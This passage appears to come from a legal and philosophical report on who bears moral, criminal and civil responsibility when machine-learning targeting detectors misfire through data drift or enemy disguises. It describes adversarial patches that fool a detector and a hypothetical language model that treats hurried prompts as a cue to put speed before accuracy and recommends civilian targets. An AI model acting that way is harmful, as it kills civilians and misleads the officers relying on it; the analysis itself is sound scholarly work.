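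The case that developers could not have foreseen a failure is stronger for weapons that keep learning after delivery. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, argues that even the most careful designers can't foresee how such a weapon will act, because they can't know what it will encounter. In Scherer's invented example, a weapon in Sana'a, Yemen, fires at a house and kills ten civilians because similar houses in the Caucasus had often held snipers. Soldiers who knew the street would have realised that glare from a nearby glass building made the house a poor place for a sniper, but the weapon's designers could not have known about that building.

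Everyday judgements of blame, however, often depend on whether someone could have foreseen the type of outcome rather than the exact outcome. The encyclopedia describes a teacher who knows she should prepare for class, doesn't, and then answers an important question wrongly. She seems responsible for the wrong answer even though she could not have predicted the question. In a harder case from Vargas, a schoolboy named Jeff sets out to become a jerk because jerks seem popular, and years later he is rude to employees he is laying off. Vargas thinks we would naturally blame Jeff even though he could not have foreseen this as a boy. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that Jeff could have foreseen treating some people badly at some point. The designers of Scherer's weapon could similarly have foreseen that patterns learned in one region would mislead it in another, as Project Maven's staff knew by 2018.

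The difficulty for this view is deciding how broad a type can be. Anyone who builds a weapon can foresee "causing something bad", so that can't be enough to make a developer responsible for every mistaken strike. A better approach is to ask what precautions a developer has reason to take, given what it knows. If it knows that some disguise will eventually work, it has reason to build in logging, a way for users to report failures, and a way to update the model. If it knows that armies alter the surfaces of their vehicles, it has reason to test the detector on painted and covered ones. Once it knows that a particular pattern fools the detector, it has reason to warn users and retrain. On this approach, a developer who took the precautions it had reason to take is not to blame for a failure that happened anyway.

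Legal tests also tend to rely on types of events, though they don't settle how broad the types should be. Under some German theories that Bo describes, causation depends on whether conditions of a given type generally produce the type of effect in question. The rule that makes commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes is stricter. Scherer explains that a commander must have had information pointing to a significant risk of the type of violation in question, and that it is not enough for the violation to have been "foreseeable" in a general sense.

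### When not knowing is itself a fault

Rudy writes in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance* that ignorance usually excuses people unless they are to blame for it. Philosophers call an act that causes or prolongs such ignorance a "benighting act". In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a pilot takes off without knowing that the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still on the ground, is engaged. If she doesn't know because she skipped the pre-flight checklist, her ignorance is a poor excuse.

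A developer can commit a benighting act by leaving snow images out of a test. In the hypothetical example, the drone's detector finds only 45% of military vehicles partly covered by snow. A developer who had suitable images and knew that the buyer fought through the winter can't excuse this weakness by saying that nobody had measured it.

Zimmerman and Neil Levy defend a stricter view, that blame must trace back to a moment when someone consciously acted against their own judgement. An engineer who thought "we ought to test this in snow" and skipped the test could be blamed, but one who never thought of it could not. Zimmerman and Levy accept that such moments are rare and that much ordinary blame is therefore mistaken. On the rival "capacitarian" view, someone can be blamed if they had the capacity and opportunity to find out and fell short of a standard that applied to them. This view suits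 weapons developers better, because they are professionals with time to use checklists, and because a company could otherwise avoid blame by hiring engineers who don't think of testing in snow.

This standard should not require perfect testing. The philosopher Daniel Miller points out that someone can blamelessly fail to foresee something that was foreseeable. After a strike, an investigator can nearly always describe a test that would have exposed the flaw. A fairer question is whether a careful developer would have run that test with the images, time and money available beforehand.

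What a careful developer should know also changes over time. Bo accepts that programmers may eventually know enough about data problems to have duties of due diligence, but assumes in the chapter that they don't yet. Since the Asser Institute announced Bo's paper in September 2022, journalists have reported Maven's poor results in snow, a US official has described how tyres on bombers make computer vision more difficult, and Russian crews have painted their trucks to confuse drones. A company delivering a vehicle detector in December 2026 can't reasonably claim that its profession doesn't know about these types of change.

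Bo's assumption is easier to defend for newer kinds of failure. Kwik imagines officers using a large language model to help analyse targets. Under pressure, they write hurried prompts, and the model treats the urgency as an instruction to put speed before accuracy. It then recommends many civilian targets. This shocks its developers, who did not know that the model responded to urgency. Anyone who has since read about this possibility has good reason to include hurried prompts in testing.

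The same reasoning weakens Scherer's defence of designers whose weapons keep learning. These designers may be unable to predict what a weapon will learn, but they chose to let it learn without testing each new version. That choice contributes to their ignorance, and they need a good reason for it.

### Whether the fault made a difference

Someone who foresaw a risk is responsible for a death only if their conduct caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that courts in the Anglo-American tradition usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, which is known as the but-for test.

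Under this test, building a detector is a cause of every strike that would not have happened without its alerts, including lawful ones. To assess fault, a court has to look at what the developer did wrong. The encyclopedia discusses a train that was speeding when a falling tree hit it. The tree would have missed the train at any other speed, faster or slower, so arguably the speeding as such made no difference. For the detector, the court would similarly ask whether a proper test or warning would have prevented the strike.

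Causation can be hard to prove. If a sailor drowns after someone has destroyed the ship's life preserver, nobody can be sure that a shipmate would have thrown it in time. Suppose the developer hid the detector's weakness on heavy trucks, and a warning would have led analysts to catch 80% of the false alerts they otherwise approved. There is then about an 80% chance that the warning would have saved a particular driver. That would satisfy a civil court that asks whether causation is more likely than not, but it is hardly proof beyond reasonable doubt.

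A missing test can be even harder to link to a death. In the earlier case of drones that misread traditional clothing, a test with 10,000 views had about a 39% chance of revealing the flaw. Skipping it might have been careless, but the test would probably have missed the flaw anyway.

The but-for test gives strange results when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. Suppose a drone model and a satellite model from different developers both flag a water truck as a target, and the unit would have attacked on either alert. Taking away one alert would not have saved the driver, so neither developer would count as a cause. Courts reject such results. One alternative test counts a condition as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Each alert passes this test because, combined with the unit's readiness to attack, it was enough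 to bring about the attack without the other alert.

Courts tend to treat failures to act differently from actions. Suppose the developer sends no warning and the commander never reads warnings. Either failure alone would have left the unit uninformed. According to the encyclopedia, courts mostly hold nobody liable in such cases, so a developer might benefit legally from showing that its customer was careless too. This is a poor reason to reduce the developer's moral blame, since it had no right to assume that nobody would read the warning.

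### Which risks count

An act can be a but-for cause of harm and still be too weakly connected to it to make someone responsible. Cupido (2021), in *Causation in International Crimes Cases*, distinguishes this normative side of causation from the empirical link between an act and its result. International courts have focused on the empirical link and left the normative side largely undefined, so Bo turns to national criminal law for guidance.

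U.S. courts call the additional requirement proximate cause. Under one common version, the defendant must have been able to foresee the harm. Scherer writes that courts in many states, perhaps most, now ask instead whether the defendant's conduct created or increased the risk.

Whether the developer caused the failure depends on what its conduct is compared with. Suppose analysts would mistakenly strike 12 of every 1,000 civilian trucks without the detector, but strike 10 with it. Delivering the detector lowered the risk, even if a particular driver would have survived without it. But if a warning about heavy trucks would have cut the figure to 2, withholding it made mistaken strikes five times as common. A developer should not escape responsibility for a fault just because its product is better than what it replaced.

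A further test, harm within the risk, compares the harm that happened with the danger that made the conduct wrong. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person carelessly drops a can of nitroglycerin. Dropping it is careless because it could explode, but the can instead cuts the victim's toe, and the victim bleeds to death. This death is outside the risk of an explosion.

The risk a developer takes by skipping snow tests includes a strike on a water truck half buried in snow. It does not include a strike in July on a van that enemy soldiers have disguised, even if the developer built the detector carelessly in other ways. A strike on a truck half covered by pale dust is harder to classify. If the skipped tests would have exposed a general weakness on partly covered vehicles, the strike is close enough to the original danger to count. If the model fails only because of the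 dust's colour, the strike probably falls outside that risk.

### Risks that belong to someone's job

Showing that the harm fell within the risk doesn't identify who in a large project should have dealt with the danger. The Asser Institute gives the example of Google's work on self-driving cars, which involved about 170 people, from designers to manufacturing specialists. Bo therefore limits each programmer's responsibility to risks connected with their function. One theory Bo draws on, which Cupido discusses, makes a person responsible for the "dangers that he creates through his activity and has the power to avoid".

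This limit excludes some faults closely related to the model. Bo argues that designing the user's display falls outside a programmer's function, and that a mistake caused by bad labels may be attributable to someone else. If a labeller marks water trucks as launchers, the programmer who trains the network isn't automatically responsible, but could be if they were supposed to check the labels and didn't.

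In dealing with drift, the model developer's role normally includes testing the detector under the conditions its customer expects, reporting the results, and making retraining possible. The integrator's role includes putting important warnings where an analyst will see them. A developer with no access to images from the field can't be at fault for failing to notice that aid convoys have arrived or that a disguise has spread, unless it refused access it could have had.

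Job descriptions can't fully settle who was responsible, though, because companies write them. If a firm assigns nobody to test the system on vehicles with altered surfaces, no engineer has neglected an assigned duty. But the manager who divided up the work knew, or should have known, that armies disguise their vehicles, and could have assigned the test. The risk therefore falls within the manager's role, even if the manager has never written code.

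### When an opponent causes the failure on purpose

In Anglo-American law, a later human act can break the causal chain between a defendant and a harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the person who acts later must do so voluntarily, without coercion, and for reasons the defendant didn't supply. They must also be seriously to blame for the harm, usually because they intended it, and carelessness alone isn't enough. A natural event breaks the chain only if it is freakishly large, so ordinary snow does not.

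An army that paints its own trucks would generally not meet these conditions. Suppose a developer retrains a detector on the striped trucks, and it then flags a civilian van with a striped logo. The crews painted the trucks to protect themselves, not to endanger the van's driver, and camouflage is lawful in war. The detector was arguably also their reason for painting them. Their choice explains why the developer retrained the model, but it does not excuse failing to test the new version on civilian vans.

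A harder case is that of soldiers who attach patches to civilian vans so that drones will attack the vans instead of army trucks. They act deliberately and want the harmful result, so under the conditions above, their act could break the causal chain.

But the detector's buyers need it to work against people who are trying to defeat it. A locksmith who sells a lock that any key can open can't escape responsibility by saying that the burglar acted deliberately, because the lock is meant to keep burglars out. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires testing against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures. Some courts ask only whether the later act was foreseeable, which is close to Bo's standard of "foreseeable types of attacks" and is the better rule for a targeting system. A developer doesn't have to defeat every possible trick, just as a locksmith doesn't have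 to make a lock that resists explosives, but the enemy's hostility should not excuse a failure to prepare for ordinary disguises.

Abrams (2023), in *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation*, argues that lawyers should trace responsibility backwards from the injury and stop when the nearer causes are enough to absorb it. In the case of the patches, the soldiers' intentional act might absorb all the responsibility, leaving none for the developer.

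This result is reasonable if the developer was careful, but it seems wrong if the developer knew that patches fooled its detector and told nobody. The soldiers' guilt doesn't make the developer's silence less serious, and more than one person can be fully responsible for the same harm. Anglo-American courts accept this when they hold each of several people who jointly cause an injury liable for all of it.

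### After the first failure

Responsibility can also change even if the model and the disguise stay the same. Kwik describes a genuine accident as a failure that occurs despite all feasible precautions, or that nobody could have foreseen even with due diligence. The first mistaken strike may be a genuine accident. But once users have reported and confirmed the problem, the next may be preventable, and Kwik argues that it would be unreasonable to keep using the system as before.

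Kwik follows the Rendulic Rule, named after a German general tried at Nuremberg, under which courts judge military decisions by the information reasonably available at the time. The first strike is therefore not judged with hindsight, but the later decision is harder to defend because more information was available by then. The rule also applies to people whose own drones have never failed, since a report from another unit whose drones run the same model is evidence about theirs.

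Kwik writes about users and commanders, but the reasoning also applies to developers if the report reaches them and they can act on it. A developer that receives a clear report can usually warn every customer, even if it lacks the images or the contract needed to retrain the model. If the military does not pass the report on, it keeps most of the responsibility for acting on it.

A developer that updates a model during a war knows more about that war than one that delivered a model years earlier. Bo notes that when programmers modify a weapon before or during an operation, the relevant foresight may concern a particular attack, not just the weapon's general use.

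Tying responsibility to reports could tempt developers to avoid receiving them. Kwik observes that a decision maker who did not know about a risk lacks the guilty mind that a criminal conviction requires. A company might therefore prefer that its engineers not know. But refusing reports of its detector's mistakes is a benighting act, so the company is morally responsible for its ignorance, at least if it had a secure way to receive the reports.

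### Four versions of one mistaken strike

These tests give different results for the hypothetical drone detector, depending on what its developer knew and did. In each version below, an operator approves a false alert and a strike kills a civilian driver.

In one version, the developer's tests show that the detector flags 24% of civilian heavy trucks, but the developer gives the military only the 5% average for all civilian vehicles. Months later, aid convoys arrive and the unit hits an aid truck. Nobody could have known when the convoys would come, but the developer knew about the weakness that made their arrival dangerous. Reporting test results was the developer's job, and a warning would probably have prevented the strike. The resulting death is the kind of harm the warning was meant to prevent. The developer therefore caused the failure, even though drift exposed it. Whether this is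 also a crime depends on intent or recklessness. If the unit had hit a small car instead, the withheld figure for heavy trucks would have had little to do with the strike.

Now suppose the developer states clearly that it hasn't tested the detector in snow and advises the military to confirm every winter alert with a second source. The commander reads this but orders the unit to act on single alerts in a snowstorm. The main responsibility then lies with the commander. This is true even if the commander was only careless, and so did not break the causal chain, because the developer did nothing wrong that a court could link to the death. The result would change if the developer had buried the warning in an appendix, or if its sales staff had told the commander that snow was no problem. If the developer had promised a winter detector, admitting that it had skipped the tests would not fulfill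 that promise.

In another version, enemy soldiers attach patches to civilian vans, and the detector mistakes one for a missile launcher. Nobody has reported this disguise before. The developer had tested the detector on painted, netted and otherwise altered vehicles, both civilian and military, and had disclosed the results. Consistent with Bo's conclusion, this failure isn't imputable to the developer, and most of the blame belongs to the soldiers who made civilians a target.

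If the developer had never tested altered surfaces, whether it caused the death would depend on what those tests would have shown. If reasonable tests, followed by a suitable correction, had a 30% chance of preventing the strike, the developer's carelessness probably didn't cause the death. If the chance were 70%, it probably did, and the novelty of the particular patches would be a weak excuse.

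Finally, suppose the enemy first uses the patches on day 1 and keeps using them after reports have reached the developer. On day 10, an inspection team confirms that a patched van was civilian, and on day 14 the military sends the developer images of several such vans. The developer could warn all users by day 15 and, at the Navy's reported speed of six days, deliver a retrained model by day 20, but it does neither.

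| Mistaken strike | Who knew about the patches | What could have prevented the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | Nobody outside the enemy force | Only good fortune, if earlier testing was adequate |
| Day 12, by the unit that inspected the van | The unit | The unit could have required a second source for vans |
| Day 18, by another unit that had heard nothing | The first unit, its headquarters and the developer | Headquarters or the developer could have warned the second unit |
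| Day 30, by the second unit, still uninformed | The same | A warning, or the retrained model if it corrected the error |

The strike on day 3 is an accident from the developer's point of view, and the one on day 12 is the unit's responsibility. The developer and headquarters share responsibility for the strike on day 18, because either could have sent a warning with almost no effort. If both stayed silent, neither can excuse itself by pointing to the other's silence, because its own warning would also have been enough to prevent the death. By day 30, the developer has also had time to retrain the model, so it is more clearly responsible for that day's strike than for the one on day 18. If headquarters had never forwarded the images or the report, the developer would be no more responsible for the strike on day 30 than for the one on day 3.

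## Criminal liability of developers

A developer who hides a detector's weakness on heavy trucks may share the blame when a strike kills an aid driver and still not have committed a crime. A war crime also requires a particular state of mind, a link to an armed conflict, and a form of participation that the law recognises, such as committing the crime or helping someone else commit it.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), applies only to natural persons. The ICC can therefore try an engineer or a chief executive, but not a company.

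### Intent and knowledge

The crime closest to a mistaken strike is attacking civilians. Under the Rome Statute, a person commits it by "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians, even if nobody is hurt. Under Additional Protocol I, the attack must be wilful and cause death or injury.

Article 30 of the Rome Statute sets a general standard of "intent and knowledge". People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Someone who blows up a plane to collect insurance on its cargo intends the pilot's death in the second sense, even if they regret it.

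ICC judges have disagreed about how certain a person must be that their actions will lead to a crime. Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, describes how the court's requirement became stricter. In 2007, pre-trial judges in the Lubanga case accepted dolus eventualis, a civil-law concept that covers people who foresee that a crime may result from their actions and accept that outcome. In 2009, judges in the Bemba case rejected this and required "virtual certainty". The appeal judges in Lubanga later endorsed the Bemba view, which now prevails at the court.

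Suppose a developer knows that drift is likely but not when or where it will occur, and expects about one strike in 200 to hit a civilian vehicle by mistake. Over 1,000 strikes, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 99.3%. Yet the developer can be 99.5% confident that any particular strike will not hit a civilian vehicle by mistake. None of the ICC cases above concerned a weapon with a known error rate, but treating the 99.3% chance as intent would go too far. Makers of artillery shells also know that some will go astray, and this doesn't mean they direct attacks at civilians.

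A developer who knows of a specific failure may have the knowledge that Article 30 requires. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) cites an argument that the article can cover a system trained in one environment and used in another "where it predictably fails". If a developer knows that a detector labels nearly every snow-covered truck as a missile launcher, and supplies it to a unit that will attack on single alerts all winter, the developer may well be virtually certain that the unit will attack trucks by mistake.

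Greipl is more concerned about people who deliberately use unpredictable weapons to commit crimes. Some scholars think Article 30 requires near-certainty even when a person wants the result. On that reading, a soldier who launches a learning weapon to kill a wounded enemy could argue that they weren't sure it would work. Greipl suggests that accepting dolus eventualis would make this defence harder and push users and developers to set clear standards of care. The lower standard would have to apply to every ICC defendant, not just those who use AI.

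### Recklessness and negligence

Recklessness, a common-law concept that overlaps with dolus eventualis, means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Dolus eventualis also depends on the person's attitude to the harm. An engineer who writes that the system will hit some aid trucks but should be released anyway has accepted the deaths. If the engineer instead writes that releasing it is risky but analysts will probably catch the errors, he or she may be reckless without having accepted any deaths.

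The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians, including in its Galić and Strugar cases. It relied on the word "wilfully" in Additional Protocol I, which, according to the Red Cross's 1987 commentary, covers recklessness but not ordinary negligence. Bo and colleagues conclude that someone who knowingly risked an indiscriminate attack with an autonomous weapon might be guilty under the protocol but not under the Rome Statute. States can adopt the recklessness standard in their own laws.

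In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, Bo puts more weight on this dispute. Few programmers want a weapon to kill civilians, so excluding recklessness and dolus eventualis would rule out their responsibility for most of the likely war crimes. Bo and colleagues leave the question more open in their SIPRI report and ask states to clarify what intent, knowledge and care the law requires of each person involved.

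Negligence means failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed. Under Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute, negligence is not enough to make someone criminally liable for an unlawful attack, though some states punish certain war crimes committed negligently. Failing to take precautions in attack isn't a war crime in itself, although a court can treat it as evidence that a commander meant to hit civilians.

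The table applies these standards to the developer who expects drift at an unknown time and place.

| State of mind | Where it is enough for attacking civilians | The developer who expects drift |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting civilians attacked | Everywhere | Does not meet it |
| Virtual certainty | Everywhere, including the ICC | Rarely meets it for a particular strike |
| Dolus eventualis | Some national laws; most scholars think it is not enough at the ICC | Meets it by accepting that civilians will die |
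| Recklessness | The Yugoslavia tribunal; some national laws | Meets it by taking an unjustified risk, such as hiding poor test results |
| Negligence | Some national laws, for certain war crimes | Already knows of the risk, so the harder question is recklessness |

Under the recklessness standard, a developer who discloses the detector's limits and supplies a monitor has a good defence, because those steps help justify the remaining risk. A negligence standard would mainly affect developers who never thought about drift.

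Coco argues that extending war crimes to negligence could ensure accountability for people who design or deploy AI systems without enough caution. One objection is that this would class an engineer who forgot a test with an officer who shells a market. Honest targeting mistakes by people usually aren't war crimes either. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller compares these mistakes with those of autonomous weapons to challenge the claim that such weapons create a special accountability gap. A reply to Heller, *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), disputes that such gaps are inevitable. A lesser offence of negligently supplying a dangerous weapon would fit careless developers better than a war crime.

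### The link to an armed conflict

A war crime must take place in the context of an armed conflict and be associated with it. In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, Gaeta (2024) argues that programmers can't, in principle, be responsible for war crimes when a weapon malfunctions, because they usually work in peacetime on systems that are not tied to a particular war.

Bo disagrees because programmers may write or update software during a conflict, and their earlier decisions still affect what a weapon does in use. Bo and colleagues accept that the link is harder to prove if the work ended before the war began.

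Gaeta's argument is strongest for a frozen model delivered years before a war. It is much weaker for the suppliers who retrained Maven's models on images of the Russian column near Kyiv, or for the Ukrainian developers who adapted their drones to new Russian camouflage. They were updating their systems for a particular war, often using images of vehicles that a user might attack next.

Correcting drift may make strikes safer, but it can also increase a developer's exposure to criminal liability by linking their work to an armed conflict. That link is only one element of a war crime, and careful retraining is evidence against recklessness. A developer who refuses to retrain is harder to prosecute because the law on crimes committed by failing to act is unsettled. The states that drafted the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule for such failures.

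Gaeta mentions another possible route, but only as an idea that needs more work. Lawyers could read the Article 36 duty to review new weapons as also binding the individuals who develop or buy them, and a serious breach might then be a crime.

### Helping someone else commit a crime

Gaeta argues that the user of an autonomous weapon always carries out the attack, even if the weapon strikes something the user did not intend. On that view, a developer could at most be an accomplice. Bo's chapter on programmers considers whether they could be perpetrators and leaves complicity aside. The SIPRI report, which Bo co-wrote, finds complicity more suitable for developers because an accomplice can act far from the scene and long before the crime.

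A developer can normally be an accomplice only if someone else commits a crime. If an operator honestly believes that a water truck is a missile launcher, the strike is probably not a war crime, so the developer has not assisted one. Complicity becomes more likely when operators learn that drift has made their alerts unreliable but continue to attack based on them.

Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's case law, an accomplice's help must have a substantial effect on the crime, and the accomplice must know that the help assists the crime. In *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons*, Winter (2021) doubts that developers would often qualify as accomplices, because the tribunal's 1999 Tadić judgment described the help as "specifically directed" at a particular crime. But the tribunal's appeals chamber rejected specific direction as a requirement in the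 Šainović case in 2014, which weakens this objection.

Winter also discusses a comparison between weapons developers and the suppliers of Zyklon B, the poison gas used in Nazi death camps. In 1946, a British military court convicted two businessmen who had supplied the gas knowing that the SS was killing people with it. A vehicle detector has lawful military uses, so a prosecutor would need stronger evidence than the sale to show that its developer knew of crimes.

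The Rome Statute makes liability harder to establish. Article 25(3)(c) covers people who assist "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime, including by providing the means. Commentators disagree about what "purpose" adds to knowledge, but Bo and colleagues expect it to be hard to prove against developers. Knowledge is enough under Article 25(3)(d) when someone intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose and knows that the group intends to commit it. An army that hits civilians because its detector has drifted usually has no such intention.

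Winter proposes using joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine that the Yugoslavia tribunal developed for people who pursue a shared criminal purpose. The doctrine could cover developers who knowingly join a campaign against civilians, but it fits cases of data drift poorly, because a developer and an army that want to destroy enemy trucks share a lawful aim.

### Continuing to supply a model after civilian deaths

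Suppose a developer supplies a detector and updates it every month. In March, the developer learns that strikes based on the detector's alerts have killed 12 civilians in vans. The deaths alone don't show that anyone committed a crime, since the unit may have checked each target properly. In April, the developer receives an inspection report showing that only 27 of 100 alerts were correct and that the commander, knowing this, has ordered attacks on every target the detector flags.

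The commander is now at least reckless, which could make further attacks war crimes under the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard. A manager at the company who reads the report and keeps supplying updates the unit needs is knowingly helping with those attacks. A court applying that tribunal's case law could convict the manager if the updates had a substantial effect on the attacks.

At the ICC, prosecutors would also have to prove that the commander had the state of mind required by Article 30 and that the manager acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime. Wanting to keep a profitable contract would not by itself establish that purpose. If the updates were meant to reduce false alerts, they would be evidence against it.

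A developer's liability also depends on how it supplies the model. If the military already runs a frozen model on its own computers, the attacks may continue without the developer's help. What the developer learned after delivery doesn't make the delivery a crime. Chatham House sees limited scope for individual responsibility unless people know that their weapon mistakes civilians for lawful targets. They can learn this from clear reports from the field.

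### Command responsibility

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are criminally responsible if they fail to prevent or punish war crimes by people under their control. A military commander who "should have known" about the crimes can be liable under Article 28 of the Rome Statute. This standard is close to negligence, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the commander intended an attack on civilians.

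The commander must have effective control, meaning a real ability to influence what subordinates do. A civilian supplier can't normally order soldiers to hold fire or discipline them afterwards. Company managers do control their own engineers, but they could be responsible for failing to prevent a crime only if those engineers committed one. A civilian superior must also have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them, which is a stricter test than "should have known".

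Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, would extend command responsibility by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". Developers and procurement officers could then count as commanders. But command responsibility depends on a subordinate's crime, and a detector can't have the intent or knowledge that a crime requires. Nor could anyone punish it. Treating the developer as its commander would in effect create a new crime of failing to control software.

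Prosecutors could more realistically use the doctrine against military commanders. Bo and colleagues report an argument that a commander could be negligent for failing to install an available update that would make a weapon more accurate. Such an update could include a model retrained to correct drift, but prosecutors would still need to prove that a subordinate committed a crime. *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War* (Cho, 2026) proposes shifting the burden of producing evidence to those with superior responsibility, because opaque software makes fault hard to prove. This would help prosecutors more against commanders than against outside suppliers.

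### Negligent homicide

Ordinary criminal law can hold people liable for deaths they did not intend. Under the US Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal laws, people who cause a death commit negligent homicide if they should have noticed a substantial risk but did not, and manslaughter if they consciously disregarded it. German law also punishes negligent homicide if the person could have foreseen the risk. A developer who carelessly skipped testing a targeting system in snow could in principle meet these standards.

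The best-known case involving AI shows how responsibility can fall on the user. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. US safety investigators found failings by both Uber and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. Prosecutors dropped the criminal investigation into Uber in March 2019 but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Lawful combatants are immune from ordinary prosecution for violence that complies with international humanitarian law, which protects an operator who made a reasonable mistake. A civilian engineer cannot automatically claim the same immunity, but prosecution would be difficult in practice. The engineer may work in one country while the victim dies in another, and it can be hard to prove that a missing test would have prevented the death.

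Military law can punish some careless killings that are not war crimes. Bo and colleagues note that existing US homicide provisions could cover some negligent conduct in war. The provisions they cite are in the military's criminal code, which applies mainly to service members and would rarely apply to an engineer at a private company.

### The record of prosecutions

No prosecution of a developer over a targeting system's error was publicly known by early December 2026, though a sealed or little-reported case could exist. In late October, the ICRC's *Contemporary accomplices?* (2026) still described the liability of companies that provide AI targeting systems as "potential".

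Wilmshurst (2026) reports that the ICC prosecutor's office stated in a December 2025 policy that it intends to investigate and prosecute cyber-enabled international crimes. The policy can't lower the standard in Article 30, so it would help prosecutors more against someone who deliberately trained a weapon to attack civilians than against a developer who overlooked drift.

The lack of cases doesn't show that developers are safe from criminal liability. Militaries have used machine-learning targeting systems on a large scale for only a few years, and prosecutors can't easily charge an engineer while militaries keep the technical cause of a strike secret.

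## Civil claims against manufacturers and contractors

A victim's family can sue a developer even if no prosecutor would bring charges, because a civil claim needs neither criminal intent nor proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Suppose the hypothetical vehicle detector, which flags 24% of civilian heavy trucks, flags an aid truck, and a resulting strike kills the driver. The detector later mistakes a friendly army truck for an enemy one, and a second strike injures a soldier. The driver's family and the soldier can bring the same kinds of claim, but they face different obstacles in US courts.

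### What a claimant has to prove

In a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the developer owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and thereby caused the injury. One common way to judge care is to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose that labelling more heavy trucks would cost $500,000 and, if aid convoys arrived, would cut mistaken strikes on them from four a year to one. If a court values the loss from each strike at $2 million, the labelling would save $6 million if convoys arrived. A developer who had reason to think convoys were 50% likely should have paid for the labelling, since the expected saving was $3 million. If convoys were only 5% likely, the expected saving was $300,000, and a court might accept the decision not to do it.

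A design-defect claim concerns the product, not the care its maker took. In many US states, the claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Courts generally judge the design as of the time of sale, so a detector isn't defective merely because the enemy repainted its trucks a year later. But a change in conditions was already foreseeable at the time of sale, so a claimant could argue that a detector with no log, no monitor and no practical way to install a new model was badly designed from the start.

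A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design. In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co* (1993), families of US Marines claimed that such a defect made a Maverick missile stray from its target and kill the Marines. A corrupted copy of a model would be a similar fault, but drift is not, because every copy of a frozen model has the same weakness.

A failure-to-warn claim suits data drift best because a product can be safe when sold and unsafe a year later. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, which many courts consult, supports a duty to warn after sale under four conditions. The seller must know, or have reason to know, of a substantial risk, and must be able to identify the people who need the warning and reach them. The risk must also be serious enough to justify the effort. Some states don't recognise this duty.

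A military supplier knows who its customer is, so it can easily deliver a warning. But if it never sees images from the field, it may not know there is anything to warn about. Because the warning would go to the military, the driver's family would also have to show that commanders would have acted on it.

### The government contractor defence

In April 1983, a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, partly because the escape hatch opened outwards, so water pressure would hold it shut. A jury awarded $725,000.

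In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that federal law can block such claims. State law can't make a contractor pay for a design defect in military equipment if:

1. the government approved "reasonably precise" specifications for it;
2. what the contractor delivered matched them; and
3. the contractor disclosed any dangers that it knew about and officials didn't.

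Congress allows people to sue the government for its employees' carelessness, but not for their discretionary decisions. The majority held that choosing a military design is such a decision, because it may involve trading safety for combat effectiveness. If juries could hold contractors liable for following the chosen design, contractors would raise their prices, and the government would end up paying for decisions that Congress had protected from lawsuits.

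The majority described two purchases that would not qualify. If an official orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has no significant interest in which way the hatch opens. If the government specifies an air conditioner's cooling capacity but not how to build it, the maker can add a safety feature that state law requires and still meet the contract.

Justice William Brennan, dissenting, objected that the approval might be just a "rubber stamp" from an official who lacked the expertise to notice a defect. The defence would also protect a company that missed a flaw any competent engineer would have found. The warning condition doesn't prevent this, because it covers only dangers the supplier knows about, and a developer that never tests its detector in snow has no poor results to disclose.

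### Specifications for a learned model

A developer can't show how a neural network will treat a snow-covered truck in the way that drawings show which way a hatch opens. Much therefore depends on what the military actually approved.

| What the military approved | What went wrong | How well the defence fits |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy of at least 94%, with the method left to the developer | Frequent false alarms on heavy trucks | Poorly, because the specification doesn't mention trucks |
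| A 24% false-alarm rate on heavy trucks, after officials saw the alternatives | A false alert on a heavy truck | Well, because officials knowingly accepted this rate |
| Training on images that the military had labelled itself | A water truck flagged because the military had labelled similar trucks as launchers | Well, unless the developer knew about the bad labels and kept quiet |
| The exact file of model weights, after tests in summer | Errors in snow | Doubtful |

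The Court explained that the specification and conformity conditions are meant to ensure that a government officer considered the design feature in question. A file of weights is as precise as any blueprint, and every copy conforms to it exactly, but nobody can learn from its several million numbers that the model confuses snowy trucks with launchers. Approving the file should therefore protect the developer only for behaviour that tests or documents had revealed to the officials.

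Judges sometimes reject the defence because the specifications were too imprecise. After Hurricane Katrina, people whose property had flooded sued Washington Group International, which had worked in New Orleans for the Army Corps of Engineers. The Fifth Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court, denied the company immunity because the specifications for its work were not reasonably precise.

The way the Pentagon now buys software may weaken the defence further. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has bought Maven Smart System licences and Anduril sea drones as "commercial items", a category that exempts sellers from some pricing rules. A company that sells a standard product will find it harder to argue that the government designed it. Toh and Ayoub add that the military also demands features that are rare in the commercial market, such as the ability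 to handle classified information. The defence could cover a fault in one of those features without covering the underlying vision model.

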